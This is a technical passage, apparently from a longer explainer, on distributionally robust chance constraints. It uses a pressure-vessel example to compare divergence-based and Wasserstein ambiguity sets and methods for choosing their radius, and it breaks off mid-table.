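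For two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations σ and 1, the divergence is ½(σ² − 1 − ln σ²). With σ = 1.5 this is 0.22, so the set needs a radius of at least 0.22 to include the true distribution. At that radius, the 1% limit becomes about one in a trillion. A standard normal variable exceeds 7.0 with that probability, so the margin is 7.0 and the highest permitted setting is 3.0.

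Most of this margin protects against distributions that look nothing like the true one. A margin of 3.7 is enough for every normal distribution in the ball, including those with a shifted mean. The worst case is a mixture that follows the nominal distribution 99% of the time and otherwise lands just past 7.0. It multiplies the likelihoods there by about nine billion, but it stays in the ball because the divergence depends on the logarithm of that factor, weighted by a probability of only 1%.

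The margin also depends heavily on the far tail of the nominal distribution, and no realistic amount of data can check that tail at a level of one in a trillion. If the nominal distribution were a Student t with three degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1, the same radius would require a margin of about 5,800. A Kullback–Leibler ball with a normal nominal distribution gives a usable margin partly because the normal tail is thin.

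Hu and Hong also found that a plan that minimizes the nominal probability of harm also minimizes the worst-case probability over the ball. The worst-case probability depends on the plan only through q, so the ball never changes which of two plans looks safer, although it can make both look certain to cause harm. This matters for model exploitation because the model may underestimate the risk of one plan far more than another's. The ball applies the same stricter limit to both, so the designer has to make that limit strict enough for the plan whose risk the model underestimates most.

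### Total variation and bounded likelihood ratios

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Over a ball of radius θ around a normal nominal distribution, the worst-case probability of harm is q + θ, up to a maximum of 1. The constraint therefore becomes q ≤ ε − θ. Jiang and Guan derived this result using a distance defined as twice this one. Once the radius reaches ε, no plan with any nominal chance of harm can pass.

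That makes total variation nearly useless for strict limits. The distance between the vessel's nominal and true distributions is 0.19, nineteen times the 1% limit. A ball of radius 1% would cover an error of only about 2% in the standard deviation and would use up the whole limit.

Reversing the order of the Kullback–Leibler divergence causes a similar problem. The ball then needs a radius of 0.13 to include the true distribution. By the formula in the previous section, a ball of that size contains a distribution under which the probability of harm is at least 12%, however far the vessel operates from its bursting point. The reversed order, which the previous section's optimality theorem uses, therefore suits sampling error, where the radius shrinks as data accumulate, much better than a fixed model error of this size.

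Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, recommend a different restriction for low risk levels. Their set contains the distributions that give every event at most M times its nominal probability. The adjusted risk level is then ε/M, which tightens strict and loose limits by the same factor.

One study compared several types of set, each just large enough to cover the same 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each type, the nominal distribution was the one that allowed the smallest radius. To guarantee a 1% limit across the whole set, the limit under the nominal distribution had to be 0.49% with the likelihood-ratio bound and 0.03% with a χ² divergence. The study lists this tighter limit as zero for the Kullback–Leibler, Hellinger and total-variation sets. For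 Kullback–Leibler, Hu and Hong's formula gives about 2 in 100 billion at the listed radius, so the zero is probably rounded, but the difference matters little in practice.

However, the nominal distribution must have tails at least as heavy as those of every distribution in the set. No value of M is large enough for a set around the vessel's nominal distribution to include the true one, because the ratio of the true density to the nominal density grows without limit in the tails. The designer would first have to widen the nominal distribution. If its standard deviation is 1.5 and M is 1.5, the set includes every normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1 and 1.5, and the margin is only 3.7. But the designer must already know how wide the tail might be to choose that nominal distribution.

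The table gives the vessel's margin for sets that contain the true distribution:

| Ambiguity set | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution alone | 2.47 | 3.49 | 4.64 |
| Likelihoods at most 1.5 times those of a normal with standard deviation 1.5 | 2.75 | 3.71 | 4.81 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball, radius 0.22 | 3.50 | 7.02 | 21.1 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.5 | 6.54 | 14.9 | 47.4 |
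| Total-variation ball, radius 0.19 | none | none | none |

As the allowed risk ε becomes very small, the Kullback–Leibler margin grows at the same rate as the moment-set margin. For a standard normal nominal distribution, the Kullback–Leibler margin is roughly √(2θ/ε) and the moment-set margin is roughly σ/√ε. The divergence set roughly halves the margin here, but very small risk levels still require a large margin.

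### Events that the data never contained

The nominal distribution has so far been a smooth curve, but a designer with a log of past fluctuations might instead give each of its N readings a probability of 1/N. A ball defined by D(P‖P₀) then allows only values already in the data, as noted in the previous section.

Suppose the log has 1,000 readings from calm months and the largest is 3.24, about what a standard normal distribution would produce. Any setting below 6.76 would have been safe for every reading, so the ball permits all such settings, however large its radius. But if the true standard deviation is 1.5, a setting just below 6.76 causes harm 1.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues note that this problem is worse when there are many uncertain quantities or few data, because the sample is then unlikely to contain every possible combination.

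Some divergences allow unseen events. Kuhn and colleagues show that this depends on how fast the penalty grows as the likelihood ratio increases. The penalty in the Kullback–Leibler and Pearson χ² divergences grows faster than the ratio, so they exclude unseen events. Total variation and the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence permit them. But a ball built from either kind of divergence doesn't cover a continuous true distribution, for the reason given in the previous section. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* concludes that a ball around the raw data would have to contain every distribution to contain a continuous one.

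Jiang and Guan fix this by replacing each reading with a bell curve centred on it and averaging the curves. The result, a kernel density estimate, gives some probability to every value, so a ball around it can include distributions with larger fluctuations than any in the log. The estimate also approaches the true density as data accumulate, provided the data come from the true distribution and the designer narrows the curves at a suitable rate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization Based on Kernel Density Estimation and Mean-Entropic Value-at-Risk* applies the smoothing to the one-dimensional distribution of the loss, which avoids estimating a joint density for many uncertain quantities.

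Jiang and Guan tested their density-based set against a moment set on portfolios of four assets drawn from a pool of 30, using the preceding 2,000 days of returns for each decision. Across 100 runs covering 2008 to 2011, average final wealth was 1.118 with the density-based set and 1.010 with the moment set. All the runs cover the same four years, and the two models used different approximate solution methods, so the choice of ambiguity set may not explain the whole difference.

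For rare harms, the width of the bell curves can matter as much as the data. In the vessel's log, the estimated probability of a fluctuation well beyond 3.24 comes almost entirely from the curve around the largest reading. With a radius of 0.22, the margin is about 4.7 when the curves have a standard deviation of 0.25 and about 6.2 when they are twice as wide. The calm-month data give no basis for choosing a width that would describe a storm.

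Smoothed divergences, the repair described in the previous section, instead let the recorded values move a short distance before the relative entropy is computed, so the set can contain continuous distributions. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* measures this movement by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, or by the related Lévy–Prokhorov distance.

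Smoothing does not remove the difficulty with strict limits. Even if every reading is far from the harmful region, a 1% limit still requires r, the bound on the relative entropy, to be at most about 0.01. But if the allowance for movement is very small, r must be nearly 0.13 to cover the vessel's error in the standard deviation, so the designer would have to let the data move further instead, as a Wasserstein ball does.

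## How does a Wasserstein ball turn model error into a safety margin?

A Kullback–Leibler ball compares likelihoods value by value, without accounting for how far apart the values are. A ball centered on a log whose largest fluctuation is 3.24 excludes 3.25 just as it excludes 300. Under the Wasserstein distance, 3.25 is almost the same as 3.24, because probability has to move only 0.01 to get from one to the other.

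Picture the nominal distribution as a heap of sand along the pressure axis. Moving an amount q of probability over a distance d costs q × d. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of reshaping the heap into the other distribution. In symbols,

W(P, P₀) = inf E|ξ − ξ₀|,

where ξ follows P, ξ₀ follows the nominal distribution P₀, and the infimum covers every way of pairing the two. Each pairing is a transport plan, which fixes how much probability goes from each starting point to each destination.

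In the vessel example, moving every value z to 1.5z turns the nominal distribution into the true one with the least average movement. Each value moves a distance of 0.5|z|, and the average of |z| under a standard normal distribution is 0.80, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.40. A ball around the nominal distribution must have at least this radius to contain the true one.

Chen and colleagues describe the radius θ as a transport budget, meaning that the ball contains every distribution that can be made from the nominal one by moving probability mass an average distance of at most θ. They credit Pflug and Wozabal with first proposing such a set in 2007. Work published in 2018 showed that many optimization problems over these sets have convex reformulations. Researchers had long believed that such problems were almost always intractable.

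### The worst case, step by step

An adversary with a transport budget of θ could make harm as likely as possible by moving the probability closest to the harmful region just to the region's edge, then continuing outwards until the budget runs out. Probability already in the region uses none of the budget.

Suppose the vessel's log has ten readings, each with probability 1/10: 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.4, −0.8, −1.3 and −2.5. At a setting of 7, the vessel bursts if the fluctuation reaches 3, so the highest reading is 0.9 below the bursting point. With a radius of 0.3, the adversary can move whole readings by a total distance of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 units.

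| Reading | Distance to harm | Share moved | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.9 | all | 0.9 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | all | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 24% | 0.5 |
| The other seven | 2.5 or more | none | 0 |

After the adversary moves two readings to the bursting point, only 0.5 of the allowed movement remains, and moving the third would take 2.1. The adversary therefore moves 24% of the third reading's probability and leaves the rest in place. The worst-case probability of harm is 2.24/10, or about 22%, although no recorded fluctuation would have burst the vessel at this setting.

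The same procedure works for any number of readings and uncertain quantities. The worst-case distribution needs at most N + 1 points because the adversary splits at most one of the N readings. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (Bomze, De Vicente and Küçükyavuz, 2026) gives this bound when restating the result.

When the nominal distribution is a smooth curve, the adversary moves everything within some cut-off distance of the harmful region into it, and nothing beyond that distance. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) proves that the worst-case probability then equals the nominal probability of an enlarged harmful region. At the setting of 7.67, which the nominal model permits, harm starts at a fluctuation of 2.33, but a budget of 0.40 is enough to move everything above 0.45 into the harmful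 region. The worst-case probability of harm is therefore the nominal probability of exceeding 0.45, about 32%. The probability of harm under the true distribution is 6%.

The paper applies this to an insurer that might run out of money. A standard approximation replaces the stream of claims with Brownian motion, a continuous random path that depends only on the mean and variance of the claims. In the test, claim sizes had a heavy tail, and the approximation badly underestimated the probability of ruin. The worst-case probability over a ball around the Brownian model was too high but of the right order of magnitude. Enlarging the harmful region amounts to giving the insurer less money at the start. The worst-case probability of ruin with an initial reserve of 100 was the same as the uncorrected model's probability with a reserve of about 51.

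### The sum-of-distances theorem

A planner doesn't need to construct the worst-case distribution to check whether a decision is safe. For a decision x, let d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_N be the distances from the N readings to the harmful region, in increasing order. Chen and colleagues prove that the robust chance constraint holds exactly when

(1/N) · (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_εN) ≥ θ.

The left-hand side is the minimum transport cost of moving a fraction ε of the probability into the harmful region. If this cost is at least θ, the adversary cannot push the probability of harm above ε. If it is less than θ, the adversary can move a fraction ε without reaching the limit, and so can move a little more.

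With ten readings and a permitted harm probability of 20%, only the two nearest readings count. At a setting of 7, their distances are 0.9 and 1.6, and (0.9 + 1.6)/10 = 0.25, which is below the radius of 0.3, so the constraint rules out this setting. Lowering the setting by 0.25 adds 0.25 to both distances and raises the left-hand side to 0.3, so the highest permitted setting is 6.75. Without the ball, a planner who simply counted harmful readings could run the vessel at just under 9.1, where two of the ten readings would burst it.

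If εN is not a whole number, the sum also includes the next distance multiplied by the fractional part of εN. The theorem needs a positive radius because at θ = 0 the inequality always holds, even for a setting at which every reading causes harm. When there are several ways to fail, as in a joint chance constraint, each reading's distance is measured to the nearest failure.

*On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (Xie, 2020) derives an equivalent condition in terms of conditional value-at-risk, which a later section uses for computation.

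By the theorem, plans with the same worst-case harm probability under a Kullback–Leibler ball can have different safety margins under a Wasserstein ball. Suppose neither of two plans would have caused harm in any of 1,000 readings. The ten readings closest to harm are on average 0.5 away from it under the first plan and 5 away under the second. A Kullback–Leibler ball around the raw log gives both plans a worst-case harm probability of zero. With a Wasserstein ball and a 1% limit on the probability of harm, the first plan passes only if the radius is at most 0.005, while the second passes up to 0.05. An optimizer therefore gains less by favoring plans that fall just short of the recorded failures.

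### Why the margin grows as 1/ε

Dividing both sides of the theorem's inequality by ε shows that the nearest ε fraction of the readings must lie, on average, at least θ/ε from harm. With θ fixed, a limit ten times stricter requires ten times the distance. In the ten-reading example, a 1% limit involves only a tenth of the nearest reading's weight. That reading would have to be 0.3/0.01 = 30 units from the bursting point, so the highest permitted setting would be −22.1.

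For a smooth nominal distribution, the required margin is approximately

θ/ε + (the average of the largest ε fraction of fluctuations).

With the vessel's normal distribution and a 1% limit, the first term is 0.399/0.01 = 39.9 and the second is 2.67. The margin is therefore 42.6, although 3.49 would be enough. *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Shen and Jiang, 2021) gives an exact formula for balls centred on a normal distribution, which also produces 42.6.

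The margin is so large because the adversary changes only the top 1% of the nominal distribution, while the actual error is spread across nearly all of it. Stretching the nominal distribution to a standard deviation of 1.5 moves nearly all the probability a little, and the top 1% accounts for only about 3% of the total transport cost. The adversary instead uses the whole transport budget to move that 1% from an average of 2.67 to 42.6. Both resulting distributions are the same distance from the nominal one, so any Wasserstein ball around it that contains one also contains the other.

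Even at a setting of zero, where the margin is 10 and the vessel produces nothing, the constraint can be met only for radii up to about 0.073. A ball of that size covers an error of only 9% in the standard deviation. A radius of about 0.008 would produce exactly the right margin of 3.49, but it is roughly a fiftieth of the radius needed to include the true distribution. The bound can hold even though the ball excludes the true distribution, but a designer who doesn't know that distribution can't identify the right radius.

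Physical limits can cap the margin needed. If the designer can show that no fluctuation ever exceeds 12, the adversary cannot put probability beyond that point, so a margin just above 12 is safe for any radius. Xie's reformulation lets the uncertain quantities take any real value, which he acknowledges can make the constraint more conservative.

### Making long moves more expensive

The distance used so far is the same whether 1% of the probability moves 100 units or all of it moves one unit. A designer can penalize long moves more heavily by raising each distance moved to a power p before averaging, then taking the p-th root of the average. This gives the order-p Wasserstein distance, which *ALSO-X#* (2023) defines for every order from 1 to infinity.

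*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros, 2018) extends the exact condition to finite orders p. The p-th power of the distance, averaged over the nearest ε fraction of the readings, must be at least θᵖ/ε. If those readings all lie at about the same distance, that distance must be at least θ/ε^(1/p). At order 2, making ε 100 times smaller therefore makes the required distance only 10 times larger.

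The radius needed to contain the true distribution rises with the order. For the vessel it is 0.40 at order 1, 0.50 at order 2 and 0.66 at order 4. The gentler growth in 1/ε more than makes up for this:

| Ball just large enough to hold the true distribution | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, radius 0.40 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 402 |
| Order 2, radius 0.50 | 4.27 | 7.66 | 19.2 |
| Order 4, radius 0.66 | 3.34 | 4.69 | 7.04 |
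| True distribution alone | 2.47 | 3.49 | 4.64 |

With an order-2 ball and a 1% limit, the average squared distance from the top 1% of fluctuations to harm must be 0.5²/0.01 = 25. These fluctuations have a mean of 2.67 and a variance of 0.10, so the margin is 2.67 + √(25 − 0.10), or 7.66, and the highest permitted setting is 2.34. The margin is close to the 7.02 required for the Kullback–Leibler ball in the previous section.

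A ball of order 2 behaves much like a limit on the variance. The nominal distribution has a root-mean-square fluctuation of 1, and the transport can add at most 0.5, so every distribution in the ball has a fluctuation of at most 1.5. As with a moment set, the margin grows roughly as 1/√ε. The margin is smaller than the moment set's 14.9 because the ball also keeps most of the probability near the nominal distribution.

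But a higher order gives a smaller margin because it excludes some distributions, and these may include the faults that worry a safety engineer. Suppose the sticking valve from the previous section adds its 12 units of pressure one time in fifty. The resulting distribution is only 0.24 from the nominal one at order 1, so the order-1 ball contains it. At order 2 the distance is about 1.4, well beyond the radius of 0.5, so the order-2 ball excludes it. A vessel run with the order-2 margin of 7.66 would burst about 2% of the time under this fault, twice the limit. Part of the larger order-1 margin protects against rare, large failures like this one.

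Higher-order balls also limit how heavy the tails can be. If the nominal distribution is normal, an order-4 ball of any finite radius contains only distributions with a finite fourth moment. It therefore excludes the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, as does the fourth-moment limit in the previous section.

At infinite order, the radius limits how far any probability can move, regardless of the amount. *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* (2020) shows that the robust constraint then becomes an ordinary chance constraint. The planner adds θ to the nominal margin, which gives 2.33 + θ for the vessel at a 1% limit. This resembles the older method of requiring safety at every point within θ of each sample.

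No infinite-order ball contains the vessel's true distribution, because the stretch moves a value z by 0.5|z|, which is unbounded. A radius of 1.16 still gives the right margin at a 1% limit, but it is too small for stricter limits. At a 0.1% limit it gives a margin of 4.25, and the true harm rate is 0.23%. As the limit tightens, this margin grows only as fast as the nominal model's tail quantile, whereas the margin it replaced grows too fast.

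### Which errors count as small

The ball also depends on the ground metric, the rule for measuring the distance between two outcomes. If pressure is the only uncertain quantity, choosing the metric is mostly a matter of choosing units. With several uncertain quantities, the designer has to decide how an error in pressure compares with an error in temperature, and whether many small errors together count as a large one.

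When safety is a linear condition a(x)ᵀξ < b(x), the distance from a safe reading ξ to harm is the slack, b(x) − a(x)ᵀξ, divided by the dual norm of a(x), which is the most that a(x)ᵀξ can change when ξ moves by one unit. A metric that assigns a small distance to an error therefore puts safe readings closer to harm for every decision that is sensitive to that error.

Bomze and colleagues study a problem where this matters a great deal. A planner divides a fixed total among several options, such as the assets in a portfolio, and the loss depends on an uncertain matrix of coefficients. The planner can measure the matrix of errors by its largest entry or by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If every entry in a ten-by-ten matrix is wrong by 0.1, the error is 0.1 by the first measure and 1 by the second.

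The choice of measure changes which plans look safe. With the largest-entry measure, the dual norm is 1 for every portfolio, so the θ/ε requirement is the same for all of them. With the Frobenius norm, the dual norm equals the sum of the squared shares, so a portfolio split equally among ten assets needs only a tenth of the slack that a single-asset portfolio needs. This reduction is justified only if errors in different entries are unlikely to occur together. Bomze and colleagues choose the largest-entry measure because it makes the problem easier to solve, which is reasonable but has no bearing on what errors the model is likely to contain.

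Shen and Jiang scale the metric by the nominal covariance so that it measures distance in standard deviations. An error of one unit is then small for a quantity that normally varies by ten units and large for one that normally varies by a tenth of a unit. The scaling removes the dependence on units and gives a convenient constraint, in which the margin is a fixed multiple of the nominal standard deviation of a(x)ᵀξ.

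Scaling the metric also builds the model's errors into it. In the earlier eleven-vessel example, the optimizer picked the vessel whose standard deviation the model underestimated most. A scaled metric gives that vessel the smallest margin. An unscaled metric with the same radius for all eleven gives every vessel the same extra allowance of θ/ε, and the underestimate affects only the much smaller second term.

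*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* allows a broad class of transport costs beyond ordinary distances. An engineer who considers a stuck valve plausible could therefore assign a low transport cost to that particular jump of 12 units and keep the cost of other long moves high, but only if the engineer has thought of the fault beforehand.

### Balls with more structure

Two papers from 2026 try to exclude implausible distributions without changing the order of the Wasserstein distance. One of them, *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization*, divides the range of outcomes into regions and gives each its own transport budget, so an adversary cannot use one region's budget in another.

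The paper tests the idea on a simulated city where a planner uses data on 100 incidents to place two fire stations, minimizing the average distance from each station to incidents in its own district. To contain the true distribution with 70% confidence, an ordinary ball needed a radius of 0.319, while the three regions needed budgets of 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. The local budgets add up to more than the single radius, but they led to better locations in 93% of 100 trials for one station and 68% for the other. The radii came from simulations that assumed a known family of distributions, and the paper leaves finite-sample guarantees for choosing the local budgets to future work.

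Local budgets would reduce the vessel's margin only slightly. Suppose the designer splits the range at 2.33 and gives each region the budget that the true distribution requires, which is about 0.013 above the split and 0.386 below it. The adversary can no longer move much of the top 1%, but can use the larger budget to move probability from just below the split. The margin falls only from 42.6 to about 42.1. Even with infinitely many regions it would be about 39.9, because the budgets limit how much transport starts in each region, not where the probability ends up. Local budgets suit average costs within a district better than rare events at the edge of the range.

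Dey and Mehrotra (2026), in *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set*, restrict the shape of the distributions instead. Their set contains only Gaussian mixtures, weighted combinations of normal distributions, within an order-2 distance of a fitted mixture. A similar restriction would make the vessel's margin much smaller. If the order-2 ball of radius 0.5 contained only single normal distributions, the margin would be 3.59, barely above the 3.49 that the true distribution requires.

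With enough components, a mixture of normal distributions can approximate any distribution, including one with a remote spike, so allowing only mixtures would not reduce the margin much by itself. Dey and Mehrotra also limit each component's mean and covariance. In their tests, the means could differ from the fitted values by 5% or 10%, and the covariances could shrink or grow by a factor of two or three.

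They tested the method on energy allocation at an electric-vehicle charging station, with targets for how often the plan should meet its service requirement on held-out data. A simpler version, which could reweight the components but not alter them, missed every target. The full version met the 95% target in every configuration, with success rates between 95.04% and 97.71%. Only configurations with the wider range of means and the largest radius met the 99% target, with success rates up to 99.17%. The full version's objective was 1.5% to 5% worse than the simpler version's, and its computation took about 5 to 24 hours.

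These results depend on the fitted mixture having roughly the right components. The stuck valve would add a cluster of fluctuations around 12, far above any reading in the vessel's log. Limits of 10% on the means would exclude that cluster, whatever the ball's radius.

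## How large should the radius be?

The vessel's order-1 ball needed a radius of 0.40 to contain the true distribution, but finding that number required knowing the true distribution. A designer can choose the radius from the data if the only error comes from the finite sample, but if the model is wrong, the designer cannot learn how large the radius has to be by collecting more data of the same kind.

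### The concentration radius

Suppose a log contains N independent readings. The empirical distribution P̂ puts probability 1/N on each, and it approaches the distribution P₀ that produced them as N grows. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bounded the chance that P̂ is still far away. One version assumes light tails, meaning that the average of exp(‖ξ‖^a) is finite for some a > 1. With m uncertain quantities and any θ up to 1,

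P( W(P̂, P₀) ≥ θ ) ≤ c₁ exp( −c₂ N θ^max(m,2) ),

where the constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on m and the tails. (With exactly two quantities there is an extra logarithmic factor.) Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives the radius

θ = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m,2)).

A ball of this radius around the log contains P₀ with probability at least 1 − β, so the coverage argument applies to every plan an optimizer might choose. Reducing β increases the radius only slightly because β appears inside a logarithm.

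The formula is hard to use because its constants depend on the average of exp(‖ξ‖^a). Rare extreme values dominate that average, so a designer must already know something about the tail to compute the radius. The Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom fails the light-tail condition. Fournier and Guillin also give a bound for such distributions, but its failure probability falls only as a power of N, so a small β requires a large radius or many samples.

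Even the smallest radius that could work is large for a strict risk limit. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their means. With 1,000 readings from the vessel's true distribution, the sample mean is off by more than 0.093 about 5% of the time, so any fixed radius with 95% coverage must be at least 0.093. At a 1% risk level, the θ/ε part of the margin is then 9.3. Adding the average of the ten highest readings, about 4.0, brings the margin to 13.3. With that margin the vessel cannot run, even though the log came from exactly the right conditions and a margin of 3.49 would be safe. Allowing any positive setting would take at least 2,400 readings.

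Because θ shrinks as 1/√N here, keeping θ/ε constant takes a hundred times as much data for each tenfold reduction in ε. An order-2 ball has a margin of θ/√ε, which grows more slowly as ε falls, but in Fournier and Guillin's general bound its radius shrinks only as N^(−1/4) for up to three quantities, so the data requirement still grows as 1/ε². This slow rate occurs when the probability is in separate clusters. If the sticking valve adds 12 units one time in fifty, the fault frequency estimated from 1,000 readings is typically off by 0.44 percentage points. Correcting that error moves 0.44% of the probability across the 12-unit gap, which contributes about 0.05 to the order-1 distance and 0.8 to the order-2 distance.

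### The cost of extra dimensions

Halving the radius takes four times as much data when there is one uncertain quantity, but 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times as much when there are ten, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

Fournier and Guillin show that no analysis can remove the dependence on dimension in general. Their example is a uniform distribution on a cube divided into about N equal cells. With N readings, there is a fixed positive chance that half the cells are empty. The probability in an empty cell has to move a distance comparable to the cell's width to reach a reading. In m dimensions, that width shrinks only as N^(−1/m). With a million readings in ten dimensions, each cell is still a quarter as wide as the cube.

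In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a volume calculation shows that no set of 1,000 readings comes within 0.41 of the true distribution. About a million readings could at best reduce this distance to 0.21. With a radius of 0.41 and a 1% limit, the 1% of readings nearest to harm must be on average 41 units from it, but the cube's longest diagonal is only 3.2. No decision that can cause harm anywhere near the cube will therefore pass, unless the designer uses the cube's boundaries to limit the worst case.

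### Radii for one decision problem

A decision usually depends on only a few features of the distribution, and covering just those features takes far less data. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, look for the smallest radius at which the truly optimal decision is optimal under at least one distribution in the ball. In linear regression, for example, the best coefficients leave prediction errors that are uncorrelated with the inputs. They set the radius to a high quantile of the distance the data would have to move for the true coefficients to satisfy that condition.

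If a decision depends only on the average of ξ, the data have to move only far enough to correct the sample average. In the ten-dimensional cube with 1,000 readings, that distance is below 0.04 in 95% of samples, about a tenth of the distance needed to cover the whole distribution. This distance shrinks as 1/√N in any number of dimensions.

This smaller ball need not contain the true distribution, so its worst-case probability of harm is not a bound on the true probability. It gives a confidence region for the best decision, but a chance constraint needs an upper bound on the chosen decision's probability of harm. The general result is also asymptotic: it holds as N grows with the number of dimensions fixed, so it gives no guarantee for a particular small sample.

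*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) proves that, for finite samples and a radius of order 1/√N up to logarithmic factors, the true expected loss exceeds the worst-case expected loss over the ball by at most a residual of order 1/N. This bound holds with high probability for all decisions at once, so it also holds for the decision chosen by optimization. Unlike the coverage argument, it depends on the complexity of the family of decisions.

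Gao's theorem also needs losses that change gradually with the outcome, but harm in a chance constraint jumps from 0 to 1 at the bursting point. A designer could replace the jump with a ramp that starts at 0 a distance w before the bursting point and reaches 1 when the vessel bursts. The average height of the ramp is at least the probability of harm, so limiting it to ε is safe. But the ramp has slope 1/w, so a ball of radius θ can add as much as θ/w to that average. To guarantee that this addition is at most ε, the ramp must be at least θ/ε wide, which is the same margin as in the previous section. The dimension no longer matters so much, but a smaller ε still requires a wider margin.

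### Resampling and held-out data

A designer can also estimate the radius with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples of size N from the log, with replacement, and measures how far each is from the log. The radius is the distance that 95% of these samples stay within. This method needs no constants, but it assumes the log is about as far from the true distribution as a resample is from the log. A resample contains only values already in the log, so much of the probability doesn't have to move to turn one into the other. With many dimensions and few readings, the true distribution can be much further from the log than the resamples are.

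The ordinary bootstrap and the concentration formula both assume independent readings. Financial returns break this assumption because volatile days cluster, so Yadav and Mehra (2026), in *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use a stationary bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive days to preserve the clustering. The vessel's log has the same problem if one rough hour tends to follow another, since 1,000 such readings contain less information than 1,000 independent ones.

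Gao notes that designers often choose the radius by cross-validation. They compute a plan for each candidate radius and keep the radius whose plan does best on held-out data. This works well for average cost, which every held-out reading helps to estimate, but less well for rare harm. A plan that causes harm 1% of the time has a 13% chance of causing none in 200 held-out readings, so a radius that is too small can easily look adequate. The search then favors radii whose plans happened to cause no harm in the held-out data.

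### Learning the radius

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, replaces the usual ball's center and radius with predictions from two models. The first predicts the distribution at the center, and the second predicts how far that center is likely to be from the true distribution. The second model is trained on simulated tasks, where the true distance is known. A conformal step then corrects its errors using T separate calibration tasks. This step subtracts the predicted radius from the true distance in each task and adds the ⌈(T + 1)(1 − β)⌉-th smallest difference to every future predicted radius.

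If the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely, its difference is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. The ball with the corrected radius therefore contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β, however poor the two models are.

Guo tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks in which a seller decides how much stock to order. The tasks used five types of demand distribution and between 20 and 500 observations each, and the target coverage was 95%. Regret is the amount by which the expected cost of the chosen order exceeds that of the best possible order.

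| Center and radius | Coverage | Mean radius | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.48 | 0.68 |
| Learned center, learned radius | 95.6% | 9.98 | 1.22 |
| Learned center, conformal radius | 95.5% | 9.96 | 1.22 |
| Learned center, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.56 | 1.22 |

The learned radius reached the target before the conformal correction, which changed almost nothing. It was larger than the bootstrap radius, and the resulting decisions had higher regret. That regret must come from the learned center, because in this problem a larger radius adds the same amount to the worst-case cost of every order and does not change their ranking.

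The conformal step mattered more for portfolios of five assets with 25 observations each, where it raised measured coverage from 80.9% to 95.3%. The bootstrap radius never covered the true distribution in 4,000 tasks. But regret was practically the same for all methods. These coverage figures are rough because Guo used a numerical approximation to the Wasserstein distance. When checked against exact values, the approximation was off by about 25% on average in the cases where it converged.

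Conformal coverage is also an average over tasks. In the stock-ordering test, it ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand distribution and sample size, so a designer who faces one of the harder combinations gets less than 95% coverage. Calibration requires many tasks whose true distributions are known or safely approximated, which a single real system does not provide.

### Calibrating a safety score

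Once a plan is fixed, its safety often depends on a single score for each reading, such as the load on a bridge's weakest beam. The designer can then ignore the dimension of the original uncertainty and estimate a high quantile of that score. The vessel's fluctuation ξ is already a one-dimensional score.

As with the scenario approach, 299 readings from the true conditions give 95% confidence of meeting a 1% limit on the probability of harm if the controller uses the largest reading as its safety margin. With 1,000 readings, the fifth largest is enough for the same confidence. Neither margin requires an assumption about the tails. For the vessel, these margins would typically be about 4.3 and 3.9, compared with 13.3 for the smallest possible Wasserstein radius with 95% coverage.

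This is a form of conformal prediction. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare it with Wasserstein robustness, treating both as corrections to an estimated quantile. Conformal prediction raises the quantile's level, so the controller uses roughly the 99.5% point of the log instead of the 99% point. Wasserstein robustness, which they define with the infinite-order distance, keeps the level and adds a radius to the quantile's value.

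The level correction works for every distribution, but the value correction depends on how thinly the readings are spread. If the density never falls below f_min anywhere in the range, a valid radius is

θ = (1/f_min) · √( ln(2/β) / (2N) ).

Suppose the vessel's true distribution is cut off at −5 and 5, so that its lowest density is about 0.001. With 1,000 readings, the 95% radius is then about 42, four times the width of the whole range. Long and colleagues note that the lowest density is usually unknown, so practitioners tune the radius and lose the guarantee.

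Their experiments show that a tuned radius can differ little from the conformal correction. In one, a simple model predicted where vehicles would be in six seconds, and each method drew a circle around the prediction that was meant to contain the true position 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the calibration 1,000 times, using 1,000 trajectories each time, and counted how often the circle reached 90% coverage.

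| Method | Mean circle radius | Calibrations that reached 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 24.0 m | 55.4% |
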